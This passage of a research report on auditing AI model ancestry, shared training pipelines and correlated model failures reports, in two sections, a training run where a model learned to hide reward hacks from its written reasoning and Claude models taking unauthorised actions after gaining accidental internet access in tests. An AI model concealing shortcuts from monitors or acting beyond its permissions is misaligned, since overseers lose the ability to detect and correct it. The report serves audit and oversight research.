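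The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues also exposed an apparent error in the public documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model that many researchers use. The documentation describes the training data as free of duplicates, but the test strongly suggested that the model was trained on the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). The researchers also found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real descendant, which is a serious weakness of any test that relies on similar outputs alone.

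### Looking for a teacher

None of these methods is designed to find a teacher whose base weights differ from the student's. Zhu and colleagues count a student and its teacher as independent if their training started from separate random weights. Stemma's benchmark groups a distilled model with the base it started from, so a Mistral model trained on a DeepSeek model's answers counts as a relative of Mistral.

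The closest test for D's case comes from Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*. One of them works at OpenAI, which has an interest in catching companies that train on its models' outputs. The test compares the student with an earlier version of itself, called the reference. Each candidate teacher answers a set of public prompts, and the auditor measures how well the student and the reference predict those answers:

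score = reference's loss − student's loss

Loss is the average error in predicting each token. Suppose D's base has a loss of 1.10 on B's answers and D has a loss of 0.80. B's score is the difference, 0.30. If the next-best candidate scores 0.15, B leads by 0.15. The auditor reports distillation if this margin is significantly above a threshold set on known cases. The auditor needs token probabilities from D and its base, but only text from the candidate teachers.

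The test was good at picking the right teacher from a list. For their main experiment, Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students and kept the 19 that had improved on their base models. The test picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. It also picked the right teacher from ten candidates for seven public models taught by DeepSeek-R1. In a separate trial, 32 examples from the teacher were enough for the test to rank that teacher first. But when the teacher had written its answers under highly customised instructions that the auditor didn't know, the test was right for only half of the students.

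Deciding whether any model on the list was the teacher was much harder. The test detected distillation in 13 of the 19 students: all 12 whose teachers were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, but only one of the seven taught by Llama 3.3. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list, the test produced no false positives if they had set the threshold using other students of the same teacher. When the teacher was new to the test, it wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases. An auditor investigating B for the first time would be in this second situation, where the test is less reliable.

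Hidden reasoning is another obstacle. When Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, the test never identified R1 as the teacher. Many closed services hide the full reasoning, so B's developer might be able to run the test on D when an outside auditor couldn't. The experiments also covered only students with one teacher in their last stage of training, while NVIDIA lists dozens of teachers for its Nemotron family.

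*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes another approach, which requires the student's weights but not the teacher's weights or the training data. It could help if D's weights are open and B's are closed.

### The Nemotron and Qwen study

NVIDIA's Nemotron models are a useful test case because NVIDIA built some on Alibaba's Qwen weights, some on Meta's Llama weights and some on its own weights. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports how well Cisco and VAIL's tools detected the difference when the two companies tested them in August 2026. Both companies have a commercial interest in such tools, although the one Cisco used is open source.

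Cisco's tool combines five measurements of a model's weights. VAIL's tool runs a model on fixed text and summarises how its outputs depend on its inputs. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models. VAIL used the 100 most similar from a catalogue of 1,159 models, and Cisco used the 15 most similar from 184.

| Nemotron models built on | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco |
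| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen weights | 28.1% | 20.9% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 20.4% | 11.9% |
| Llama weights | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 14.9% | 12.0% |

The main statistic, enrichment, is the Qwen share among the neighbours divided by the Qwen share of the catalogue. For VAIL's first group, the Nemotron models built on Qwen, it is 28.1% ÷ 14.9% ≈ 1.89. A typical model in this group therefore had about 28 Qwen models among its nearest 100, compared with about 15 in a random selection of 100. Both tools put the three groups in the order NVIDIA's documentation suggests, and chance alone is very unlikely to explain this.

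These figures are group averages, and individual models vary widely. With VAIL's tool, the Qwen share ranged from 0% to 54% for models built on Qwen and from 1% to 38% for those built on NVIDIA's own weights. An auditor couldn't tell from a share of 25% which group a model belonged to. The shares may also understate the Qwen connection, because when a close neighbour is another Nemotron model built on Qwen, the study counts it as an NVIDIA model.

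The models built on NVIDIA's own weights are the most interesting for the question of traits. Their Qwen share was higher than the catalogue's when measured with VAIL's behavioural tool, but about equal to it when measured with Cisco's weight tool. This would fit with the models having picked up some of Qwen's behaviour from training data that Qwen wrote, and NVIDIA does use Qwen models to write training data. But the group had only about ten models, and Chang, Shah and colleagues can't rule out that the difference comes from the catalogues or the tools.

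### Six kinds of supply-chain information

Chang, Shah and colleagues argue that a publisher's name and country reveal too little about a model, and they distinguish six kinds of information about its supply chain. The last column shows how each applies to D.

| Kind of information | What it covers | For D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisational attribution | Who developed, released or licensed the model | D's developer |
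| Model-weight provenance | Which trained weights it came from | D's base model |
| Data provenance | Where its training data came from and how they were processed | The source of the files containing B's answers |
| Model-mediated training influence | Which models wrote training data, labels or critiques, or supplied rewards | B |
| Operational control | Who hosts the model or can update it | The company that runs D's agents |
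| Behavioural characteristics | Which similarities an observer can measure | Habits that D shares with B |

The study uses "model provenance" without a qualifier only for the second kind. It takes this definition from the Model Provenance Constitution, a set of rules that Cisco published in 2026. Under it, two models are linked if one is a copy of the other, was trained further from the other's weights, was produced from it by a mechanical step such as compression or merging, or learned from it by formal distillation. A chain of such steps also counts. Training on synthetic data from another model does not count by itself.

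The narrow definition makes sense for licences. If every model trained on some of B's text counted as B's descendant, a licence on B could extend to much of the industry. The definition is less suitable for a regulator concerned with traits, because traits can pass through ordinary written answers. The line between formal distillation and synthetic data is also hard to apply, since D's developer might describe the same file of B's answers as either one, and D would learn the same things from it.

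Cisco's rules also treat two models as independent if they only started from the same random seed. But in experiments by Tang and colleagues, sharing only the initial random weights made a student more likely to pick up its teacher's preference. So the definition can exclude a relationship that affects whether traits spread, even when that relationship is in the weights.

In doubtful cases, Cisco labels two models independent, because a false link can lead to an unfair accusation and other checks may catch a missed link. For a regulator tracing a fault, a missed link is often the worse error, because it could leave a faulty model in use, while a false link might mean an unnecessary test of D. The regulator should record model-mediated training influence as well as weight provenance, and accept weaker evidence for ordering a test than for accusing a developer. Chang, Shah and colleagues likewise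 say that rules on inherited behaviour should consider both kinds of information.

### What a match proves about A, B, C and D

Each test can find some of the links in the example:

| Test | B and C share A's weights | C learned from B | D learned from B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights (Zhu and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Yes, with A's ordered data | No | Untested |
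| Shared mistakes (Stemma) | Usually | No | No, it links D to D's own base |
| Student and reference (Rawat and colleagues) | Not its purpose | Possibly, with A as the reference | Possibly, with D's base as the reference |

A very small p-value from the weight test is strong evidence that B and C share an ancestor or that one descends from the other, but it can't show which. The test would give much the same result if C had never seen any of B's answers. It would also correctly show that D's weights are independent of B's, and D's developer could truthfully publish that result while leaving B out of its records.

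An auditor investigating D could use the weight test to identify D's base, then use that base as the reference when comparing candidate teachers. A high score for B would justify asking D's developer for its training data. It wouldn't prove that D's developer used B directly, since D might have learned from another model that B had taught, or from a public dataset containing B's answers. It also wouldn't show that anyone broke a contract.

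Even proof that one model descends from another doesn't show that a particular trait passed between them, as the triggered refusals studied by Mansurov and colleagues illustrate. An auditor who finds a match still has to test C or D for the fault.

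## Audits of the training and testing steps that models share

Two models can have the same fault even if neither learned from the other. If the developers of two models used the same faulty grading program in training, both models could pick up the same bad habit, and no ancestry test would link them. An auditor who examined the grading program could find the cause once, instead of looking for its effects in every model.

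### Steps that several models pass through

AI developers rely heavily on software and data that they didn't make. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured an example AI system made up of 48 open-source projects that companies use in production. Those projects depend on 11,508 other packages, for a total of about 392 million lines of code. Dependencies add nearly four lines for each line that an operator chooses directly.

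| Shared step | How one fault could reach several models |
| --- | --- |
| Datasets | The models train on the same slanted or contaminated examples |
| Teacher outputs | Each student learns from the same answers |
| Reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer | Each model gets high scores for the same unwanted habit |
| Automated graders, which mark answers in training or testing | Each model learns to fool the grader in the same way, or passes a test it should fail |
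| Test environments | Each model gets the same unintended access or misleading instructions |
| Code packages | A bug or malicious update affects every system that runs the package |

Models that share a training or testing step are more likely to fail together, even if the average number of faulty models stays the same. Suppose ten developers each build their own grader, and each grader has a 5% chance of a serious fault. On average, 0.5 models are affected, and there is almost no chance that all ten are. If the developers all use one grader with the same 5% chance of a fault, the average is still 0.5, but there is a 5% chance that all ten models are affected. Comparing the models with one another wouldn't reveal the fault, because they would all look alike.

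Not every fault in a shared step gives models a trait. Early in 2026, attackers released a malicious version of LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to many models. It stole passwords and keys but didn't change how any model behaved. An attacker with such keys might, however, be able to alter training data or weights.

### How a signed build record works

An *attestation* is a signed record that someone ran a given step on given inputs and got a given output. It relies on hashes, which are short strings computed from the contents of a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. If B's developer were fine-tuning A, the process would be:

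1. The software hashes the inputs, which are A's weights, the training data, the code and the settings.
2. It runs the training and notes the software versions, the hardware and the start and end times.
3. It hashes the output, B's weights.
4. It puts all this in a record and signs the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it since.
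5. Before B goes into use, a release gate hashes the weights again, compares the result with the record, and checks the signature. It then decides whether the record meets the company's rules.

Records can form a chain. If C's record lists the hash of a file of answers, and the file's record lists the hash of B's weights, an auditor can trace C to an exact version of B. This is much more precise than a model name in a public summary. But the chain breaks easily. If C's developer deletes a single answer, the file's hash changes, and the auditor can connect the two versions of the file only if the developer recorded the deletion.

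Software companies already have tools for auditing how a product was built. *In-toto* is a framework for signed records, called attestations, in which a project's owner specifies the steps, their order and who may sign each one. *SLSA* (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a customer can trust such records. Its lowest level requires only that a build record exist, while its highest also requires the build service to prevent its users from forging the record. A *bill of materials* is an inventory of a product's components, and versions for AI list models and datasets as well as code. Unlike an attestation, it is not evidence of how the components were combined.

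In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a release gate that checks two sets of claims about a model. Developers would sign claims about training, such as the data versions, code and random seeds, in the in-toto format. A bill of materials would hold claims about the finished model, including its file format, scan results and the permissions it needs. The gate would then admit the model, block it, or quarantine it until someone supplied the missing evidence. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a file format that can run hidden code when opened. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing. If the team then opens the file in an isolated environment and it tries to contact an outside server, the gate can block the model.

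Tan and colleagues haven't tested the gate yet. They plan to try it on compromised packages, malicious files from Hugging Face and models with hidden triggers. They also plan to measure the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires. A gate that quarantined everything would score perfectly on that measure, so their planned count of false alarms on safe files is just as important.

The proposed training claims also have no separate entries for teacher models, reward models or graders. That is understandable in a design meant mainly to stop attackers, but an auditor tracing the source of a trait would need those entries.

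### Why software records fit AI poorly

Auditors can't check a training run by repeating it and comparing hashes, because two runs with the same data and settings usually produce different weights. With ordinary software, an independent engineer can often recompile the source code and get an identical file, so a different hash may mean that someone tampered with the original.

One reason is rounding. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many computers use, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the number format can't store the extra 1 alongside such a large number. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, so their results can differ slightly, and these differences grow over millions of training steps.

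An attacker who controls a training cluster could therefore produce a model with a hidden trigger and a valid signed record, and nobody could expose the tampering by retraining the model and comparing hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus say that SLSA and in-toto "relocate" the problem, because the customer now has to trust whoever signs the records.

One proposal is to split the training pipeline into parts. Steps such as cleaning data or converting files usually give the same output each time, so an auditor can rerun them and compare hashes. That leaves only the training itself to check by other means. An auditor could repeat the training and see whether the results were statistically similar, or the developer could use processors that sign a record of what they ran. Neither method yet works at the scale of the largest training runs.

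For traits, a statistical check might be more useful than an exact one. To find out whether a dataset causes date confusion, it could be enough for an auditor to retrain a smaller model on the same data and measure how often the confusion appears, rather than recreate every weight. Google DeepMind found the source of that trait in a similar way, by swapping teachers.

Models can also have many parents. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto can represent only steps with a single parent. This seems overstated, because an in-toto record can list any number of input files. The harder problem is that the list doesn't show what each file contributed. Model A supplied model C's starting weights and model B generated its training data, and those links carry different risks. When the parents belong to different companies, there is also no agreed rule for what each company should attest.

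Some important causes of a model's behaviour are decisions rather than files. A company might train several versions of a model and use test scores to choose which one to release. Changing the score required for release could change which version customers get, even if the training inputs stayed the same. Cesarano and Monperrus want records to include such decisions.

Even a complete and accurate record doesn't show that a model behaves well. If B's developer trains B as planned with a grader that rewards flattery, every hash and signature will be correct. Once someone discovers the fault, though, they can use the record to identify the other models that used the same grader.

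### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs of cheating. A common form is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

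Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that Google didn't use for any production model. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggested hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

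The fall in suspicious wording was misleading. If the model had started with 100 hacks and their number had grown by 26%, it would have ended with 126. The number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run after Google removed this visibility of the model's thoughts, the wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in wording, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase in hacking, because models may find more shortcuts as training continues anyway. Google uses the case to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

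A setting like this could do more damage in a shared pipeline, because every model trained with it might learn to hide the same kind of shortcut, and auditors would lose one of their best ways of noticing it. A signed record wouldn't have prevented the mistake, but if it stated which parts of an answer the grader could read, an auditor could find every other run with that setting.

Auditors may also be able to identify risky rewards before training starts. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* distinguishes rewards that conflict with the reasoning a model needs from those that don't. (In reinforcement learning, or RL, a model learns from scores on its own attempts.) In one task, a model had to track a series of coin flips while being penalised for long reasoning. It switched to abbreviations that readers could no longer interpret with confidence. Google's case seems to fit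 this account, because the model could earn a high score by taking a shortcut and avoid the penalty by not writing about it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo developed the method with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. If the method works well in practice, an auditor could use it to find out which of several rewards caused a trait, instead of inferring this from the finished model.

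### Cybersecurity tests that reached the internet

In 2026, several developers found that their models had entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such incidents. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The same outside partner built all four tests, according to both the assessment and Stan's press article, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* (2026).

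Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents with their own models, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. Anthropic's account covers only Claude, so it establishes a common supplier for Anthropic's four incidents but not for Meta's or Google's.

Correcting the partner's faulty set-up would have removed Claude's accidental internet access, but it would not have fixed how Claude behaves when it has access. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also blames motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which it had described in reports on earlier models. When the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a test, the model still took unauthorised actions.

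Anthropic's search for these incidents shows how much work a missing record can create. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude might have had internet access. In August, while gathering transcripts for the evaluator METR, it found another set of tests with internet access, and one of these contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of access, such as public web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

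If each transcript had come with a reliable record of the test environment and its network settings, Anthropic could have searched directly for every test with internet access. The record would have to describe the actual connection, because everyone thought these tests were offline and a record of the intended settings would have repeated the error. As a simple safeguard, the software could try to contact an outside address before each test and stop the test if the connection succeeds.

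Using Claude to review Claude's transcripts also creates a shared step. A weakness in the model could affect both its behaviour in a test and its judgement of that behaviour. People or an unrelated model could check a random sample of the transcripts to see whether Claude missed anything.

### Auditing a cascade

Checking each shared step separately can miss faults that build up across several steps. In March 2026, Neumann and Singh proposed that auditors examine this build-up, which they call a *cascade*, in its own right.

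One example is a company's mental health chatbot. An employee tells it, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A separate service then classifies the situation as a crisis, the company's server adds a crisis plan, and a language model writes a response to match. The employee's passing remark ends up as a formal report, even though each component might have passed its own test.

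Neumann and Singh analyse cascades by following the effects from component to component and by identifying which organisation controls each component, since that control determines who could have noticed the problem and who can fix it. They suggest research on tracking data between components and on testing systems in different configurations, but don't set out an audit procedure or say how often to audit.

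They are mainly concerned with systems already in use, but cascades can occur in training too. Suppose 2% of a teacher model's answers are overconfident in tone. A filter, a reward model and a grader select training examples in turn, and each is twice as likely to keep an overconfident answer as any other. Their share rises to about 4% after the filter, 8% after the reward model and 14% after the grader. An auditor who checked only the filter might reasonably ignore the rise from 2% to 4% and so miss the sevenfold increase across all three steps.

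An auditor could look for such effects by replacing one step at a time and measuring the trait at the end, then testing combinations of the steps that had the largest effects. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten steps with two versions of each would give 1,024 combinations. Testing only some combinations could still miss two steps that cause a problem only together, so the auditor should also test the complete pipeline.

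### What an auditor should see and how often

These cases suggest the following minimum for shared steps:

| Step | What the auditor should see | When to check again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Datasets and teacher outputs | Samples, filtering rules, removal rates and exact teacher versions | When a source, teacher or filter changes |
| Reward models and graders | Instructions, sample scores and the parts of an answer they can read | With each new version |
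| Test environments | Supplier, transcripts and results of a connection test | Before each round of tests |
| Code packages | Bill of materials and signed build records | Automatically, at each release |
| Release decisions | Required scores, actual results and any exceptions | At each release |

Annual audits alone would be too infrequent. If a developer changed its grader every two weeks, an annual audit would cover one version in 26. A grader that runs on another company's model can also change without the developer's knowledge. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and customers had no way to return to the earlier version. Developers should therefore rerun a fixed set of test answers through such graders regularly, perhaps daily, and investigate any large change in the scores.

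Software can check signatures and hashes at every release, but people will have time to examine only some training runs in detail. Suppose 5% of a developer's 400 runs use a faulty setting. A random sample of 60 would include at least one faulty run more than 95% of the time. If only one run were faulty, a sample of that size would include it just 15% of the time. Random samples are therefore best for finding widespread faults, so auditors should also choose some runs deliberately, especially those that produced a grader or dataset that many models use.

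### Protecting trade secrets

Cesarano and Monperrus propose signed claims about a model's origins that leave out confidential details. For example, D's developer might attest that its training data contained no answers from a particular faulty version of B, without revealing where the data came from. Such a claim would be only as reliable as the developer's records, so an auditor would still need to check some of those records.

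Hashes could help auditors find shared components without seeing their contents. If the developers of B and D both gave an auditor the hashes of their graders, a match would show that they used the same file. But a slightly modified grader would have a different hash, and a grader that runs only on its supplier's servers might leave the customer with no file to hash. The auditor should also keep the hashes confidential, because anyone who saw them could hash a public dataset and find out which developers had used it.

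Auditors can find some faults only by examining the material itself. A hash won't show, for example, that a grader rewards flattery. For these checks, the auditor could work on the developer's computers and take away only the results. Neumann and Singh also recommend limiting some disclosures for safety reasons, since publishing a system's safety instructions could help attackers get around them.

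When several developers use the same supplier, one auditor could examine the supplier and give each customer a report. Cloud companies already have their security controls audited this way, so their customers don't each have to inspect the same data centre. An AI test supplier could have its network settings audited without showing one developer's transcripts to another. The report would have to specify which versions and settings the auditor checked, because each customer could configure the same environment differently.

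## Sharing and comparing evaluation results

If someone has already tested one model thoroughly, an auditor of a related model can use the results to decide what to test first, and may be able to skip some tests. This works only if the results are detailed enough to compare the models prompt by prompt. Related models tend to fail on the same prompts, so ten related models that all pass a test can provide less evidence than two unrelated models that pass it.

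### What to share along with a score

Suppose B and C each fail 10 of 100 prompts. They might fail on the same ten, or C might fail on ten that B passed, but both would have a score of 90%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore urge researchers to release each model's answer to every question as well as its overall score. To compare relatives, an auditor needs at least the following:

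| What to share | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- |
| Version of the test and the grader | The score changes because someone edited a question or replaced the grader |
| Full prompts, system prompt and tools | A trait shows under one system prompt and not another, like the owl preference |
| Sampling settings and number of attempts | Ten attempts miss a behaviour with a 1% rate about 90% of the time |
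| Every result, including failures | A developer reports nine tests that its model passed and omits the tenth |
| Exact model version, base model and teachers | An auditor applies the result to a model that shares only a brand name |
| Saved answers | Nobody can rerun the test after the company retires the model |

Evaluation results depend partly on which model does the grading, because models tend to grade similar models generously. In one comparison by Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

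Saved answers matter because models quickly become unavailable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) lists 15 models from its experiments. By August 2026, the researchers could no longer query ten of them, including seven they lost access to on the same day in July.

### When a parent's result can stand in for a derivative's

Two models built from the same base can fail in nearly the same places. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 small base models, three trained on each of 25 pretraining datasets. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, and measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed on about 3,200 prompts designed to get round refusals.

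Failure rates on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.984 between two models with the same base. The correlation was 0.811 between models from separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models trained on different data. An auditor therefore learns much more from knowing that two models share a base than that they share training data. The data still had a large effect on how often a model failed overall.

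These pairs were an easy case, because B and C differ in more than the order of their training examples. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) also reports high correlations between base models and ordinary fine-tuned versions on harmful content. But a correlation shows only that two models fail relatively often on the same prompts. A parent's failure rates of 1%, 2% and 3% on three prompts correlate perfectly with a derivative's rates of 31%, 32% and 33%.

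Some developers raise the failure rate on purpose. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examined public fine-tunes, including models trained on harmful data and models whose makers had removed their refusals. Even models from the same company often responded very differently in a study by Anthropic fellows and Thinking Machines Lab that used more than 300,000 scenarios.

C is therefore worth testing for any fault found in B, and a pass in B is only a weak reason to skip testing C. A short retest usually takes little effort. If C passes all 300 randomly chosen prompts, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 1%.

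### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU lets companies reuse some safety work. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how providers of the most advanced models can show they meet their duties under the AI Act. A company that signs the code can do less safety work for a "similarly safe or safer" model. It compares that model with a "safe reference model" one risk at a time.

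A reference model must meet three conditions:

1. It either went on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or has been through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result that the company reported to the AI Office.
2. The company knows enough about it. The Code assumes this for a company's own models, and for others if the company has the weights and everything else a full assessment would need.
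3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must then raise no materially different risk scenario and score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't affect the risk. It must also have no known difference that could foreseeably increase the risk. If the model qualifies, the company doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk. The company may not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report either, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A talk on the Code, *The EU Code of Practice*, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar protections to the other two, it has little more to do for them.

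This is sensible for dangerous capabilities. If a large model can't help someone build a weapon, a weaker model with the same protections probably can't either. It is less suitable for traits, because a model can score lower on every benchmark and still be more willing to deceive. The condition on known differences covers a model's tendencies, and the Code requires a wide safety margin where information is missing, but a company that never tests the new model for a trait won't know whether the models differ in it.

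The first condition also allows an older model to serve as a reference without a full assessment. The second condition would usually stop D's developer from relying on B, because the developer has B's outputs but not its weights.

If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. That may be reasonable for a full assessment, but it is a long time to wait to check for one specific fault. A regulator could require a test for the newly discovered fault within days and keep the six-month deadline for everything else.

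### Why ten passes may count as fewer than two

Suppose an auditor averages the results of *n* models, each with variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the average is

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

With *m* independent results it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of results:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten models with a correlation of ρ = 0.6 between their failures, the effective number is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) ≈ 1.6. Adding more models barely raises it, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.7 here.

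In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between errors was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. Independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

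Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, since Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagreed about.

The discount applies when an auditor uses tests of several models to judge something beyond those models, such as whether a whole family is safe. A direct test of C is still full evidence about C. High correlation also makes the first test of a relative more informative. With ρ at 0.6, one model's results explain 36% (0.6²) of the variation in a relative's, and ten models' results explain only 56%. Much of what an auditor can learn from relatives comes from the first one or two.

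The formula can't give the chance that every model fails at once, as Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves. A small example shows why. Suppose three models each fail on half of four questions:

| Question | First case: models that fail | Second case: models that fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | All three |
| 2 | First and second | First only |
| 3 | First and third | Second only |
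| 4 | Second and third | Third only |

In both cases every pair of models has zero correlation, so the effective number of models is three. But the three models never all fail on the same question in the first case, and they all fail on a quarter of the questions in the second.

The difference also appears in real models. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems, and every model failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number of problems. But when one safe model would be enough to prevent harm from a fault, auditors should count joint failures directly instead of relying on an average correlation.

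### How often models fail together

The practice of studying deployed models as a group goes back to *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani et al., 2023). The paper examined how often every available system fails the same person, since someone failed by one product can't escape the problem by switching to another with the same fault. If three systems each misclassify 10% of people, all three will misclassify the same 0.1% of people when their errors are independent, and the same 10% when their errors fully overlap.

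Toups and colleagues compared commercial text, image and speech systems on 11 datasets, with three systems for each type of task. According to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), the systems succeeded or failed together more often than expected by chance in every setting. When one system improved, it mostly benefited people whom the others already classified correctly. In a separate test on skin images, models failed or succeeded together on darker skin more often than expected by chance. The researchers didn't find this disparity in dermatologists' judgements.

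Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

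Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the models. If companies shared detailed results, auditors could look for such pairs and then run ancestry tests on them.

Shared errors can cancel out the benefit of asking several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted.

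Choosing models from different families reduces the correlation only modestly. The table below uses measurements from Chen and from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which studied 15 open models. The effective numbers come from applying the formula to ten models.

| Measurement | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Ten models count as |
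| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen, several benchmarks | 0.528 | 0.459 | 1.7 or 1.9 |
| Chen, one harder benchmark | 0.402 | 0.380 | 2.2 or 2.3 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first method | 0.36 | 0.26 | 2.4 or 3.0 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second method | 0.42 | 0.35 | 2.1 or 2.4 |

Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's internal activations whether it treats a claim as true. They then measured how often the probes for two models accepted the same false claim. For models with error rates p₁ and p₂, this rate is

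p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this shared rate to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate at the original correlation lowers it to 4.2%. In the experiments, choosing models from different families lowered the shared rate from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other. When an auditor needs a second model to check the first, its accuracy should usually matter more than who made it.

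Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. The auditor asks two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "x is greater than y" and "x is less than y", where exactly one must be true. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. The method misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

The structure of models' answers may be a better measure of their variety than which company made them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measures shared structure by how much better two models' answers compress together than separately, after correcting for length and the characters used. Pairs with less shared structure chose the same wrong answer somewhat less often on ten unrelated groups of tests. Under majority vote,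 groups of five models chosen for variety on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups.

Similar wording alone is weaker evidence of shared faults. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that models give very similar answers even to open-ended requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply that the original comparison was with answers to unrelated prompts, so much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Some similarity remained after a fairer comparison, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

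### Should regulators require variety?

The diversity safeguards that De Mooy proposes would help most where people need at least one of several models to work. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none.

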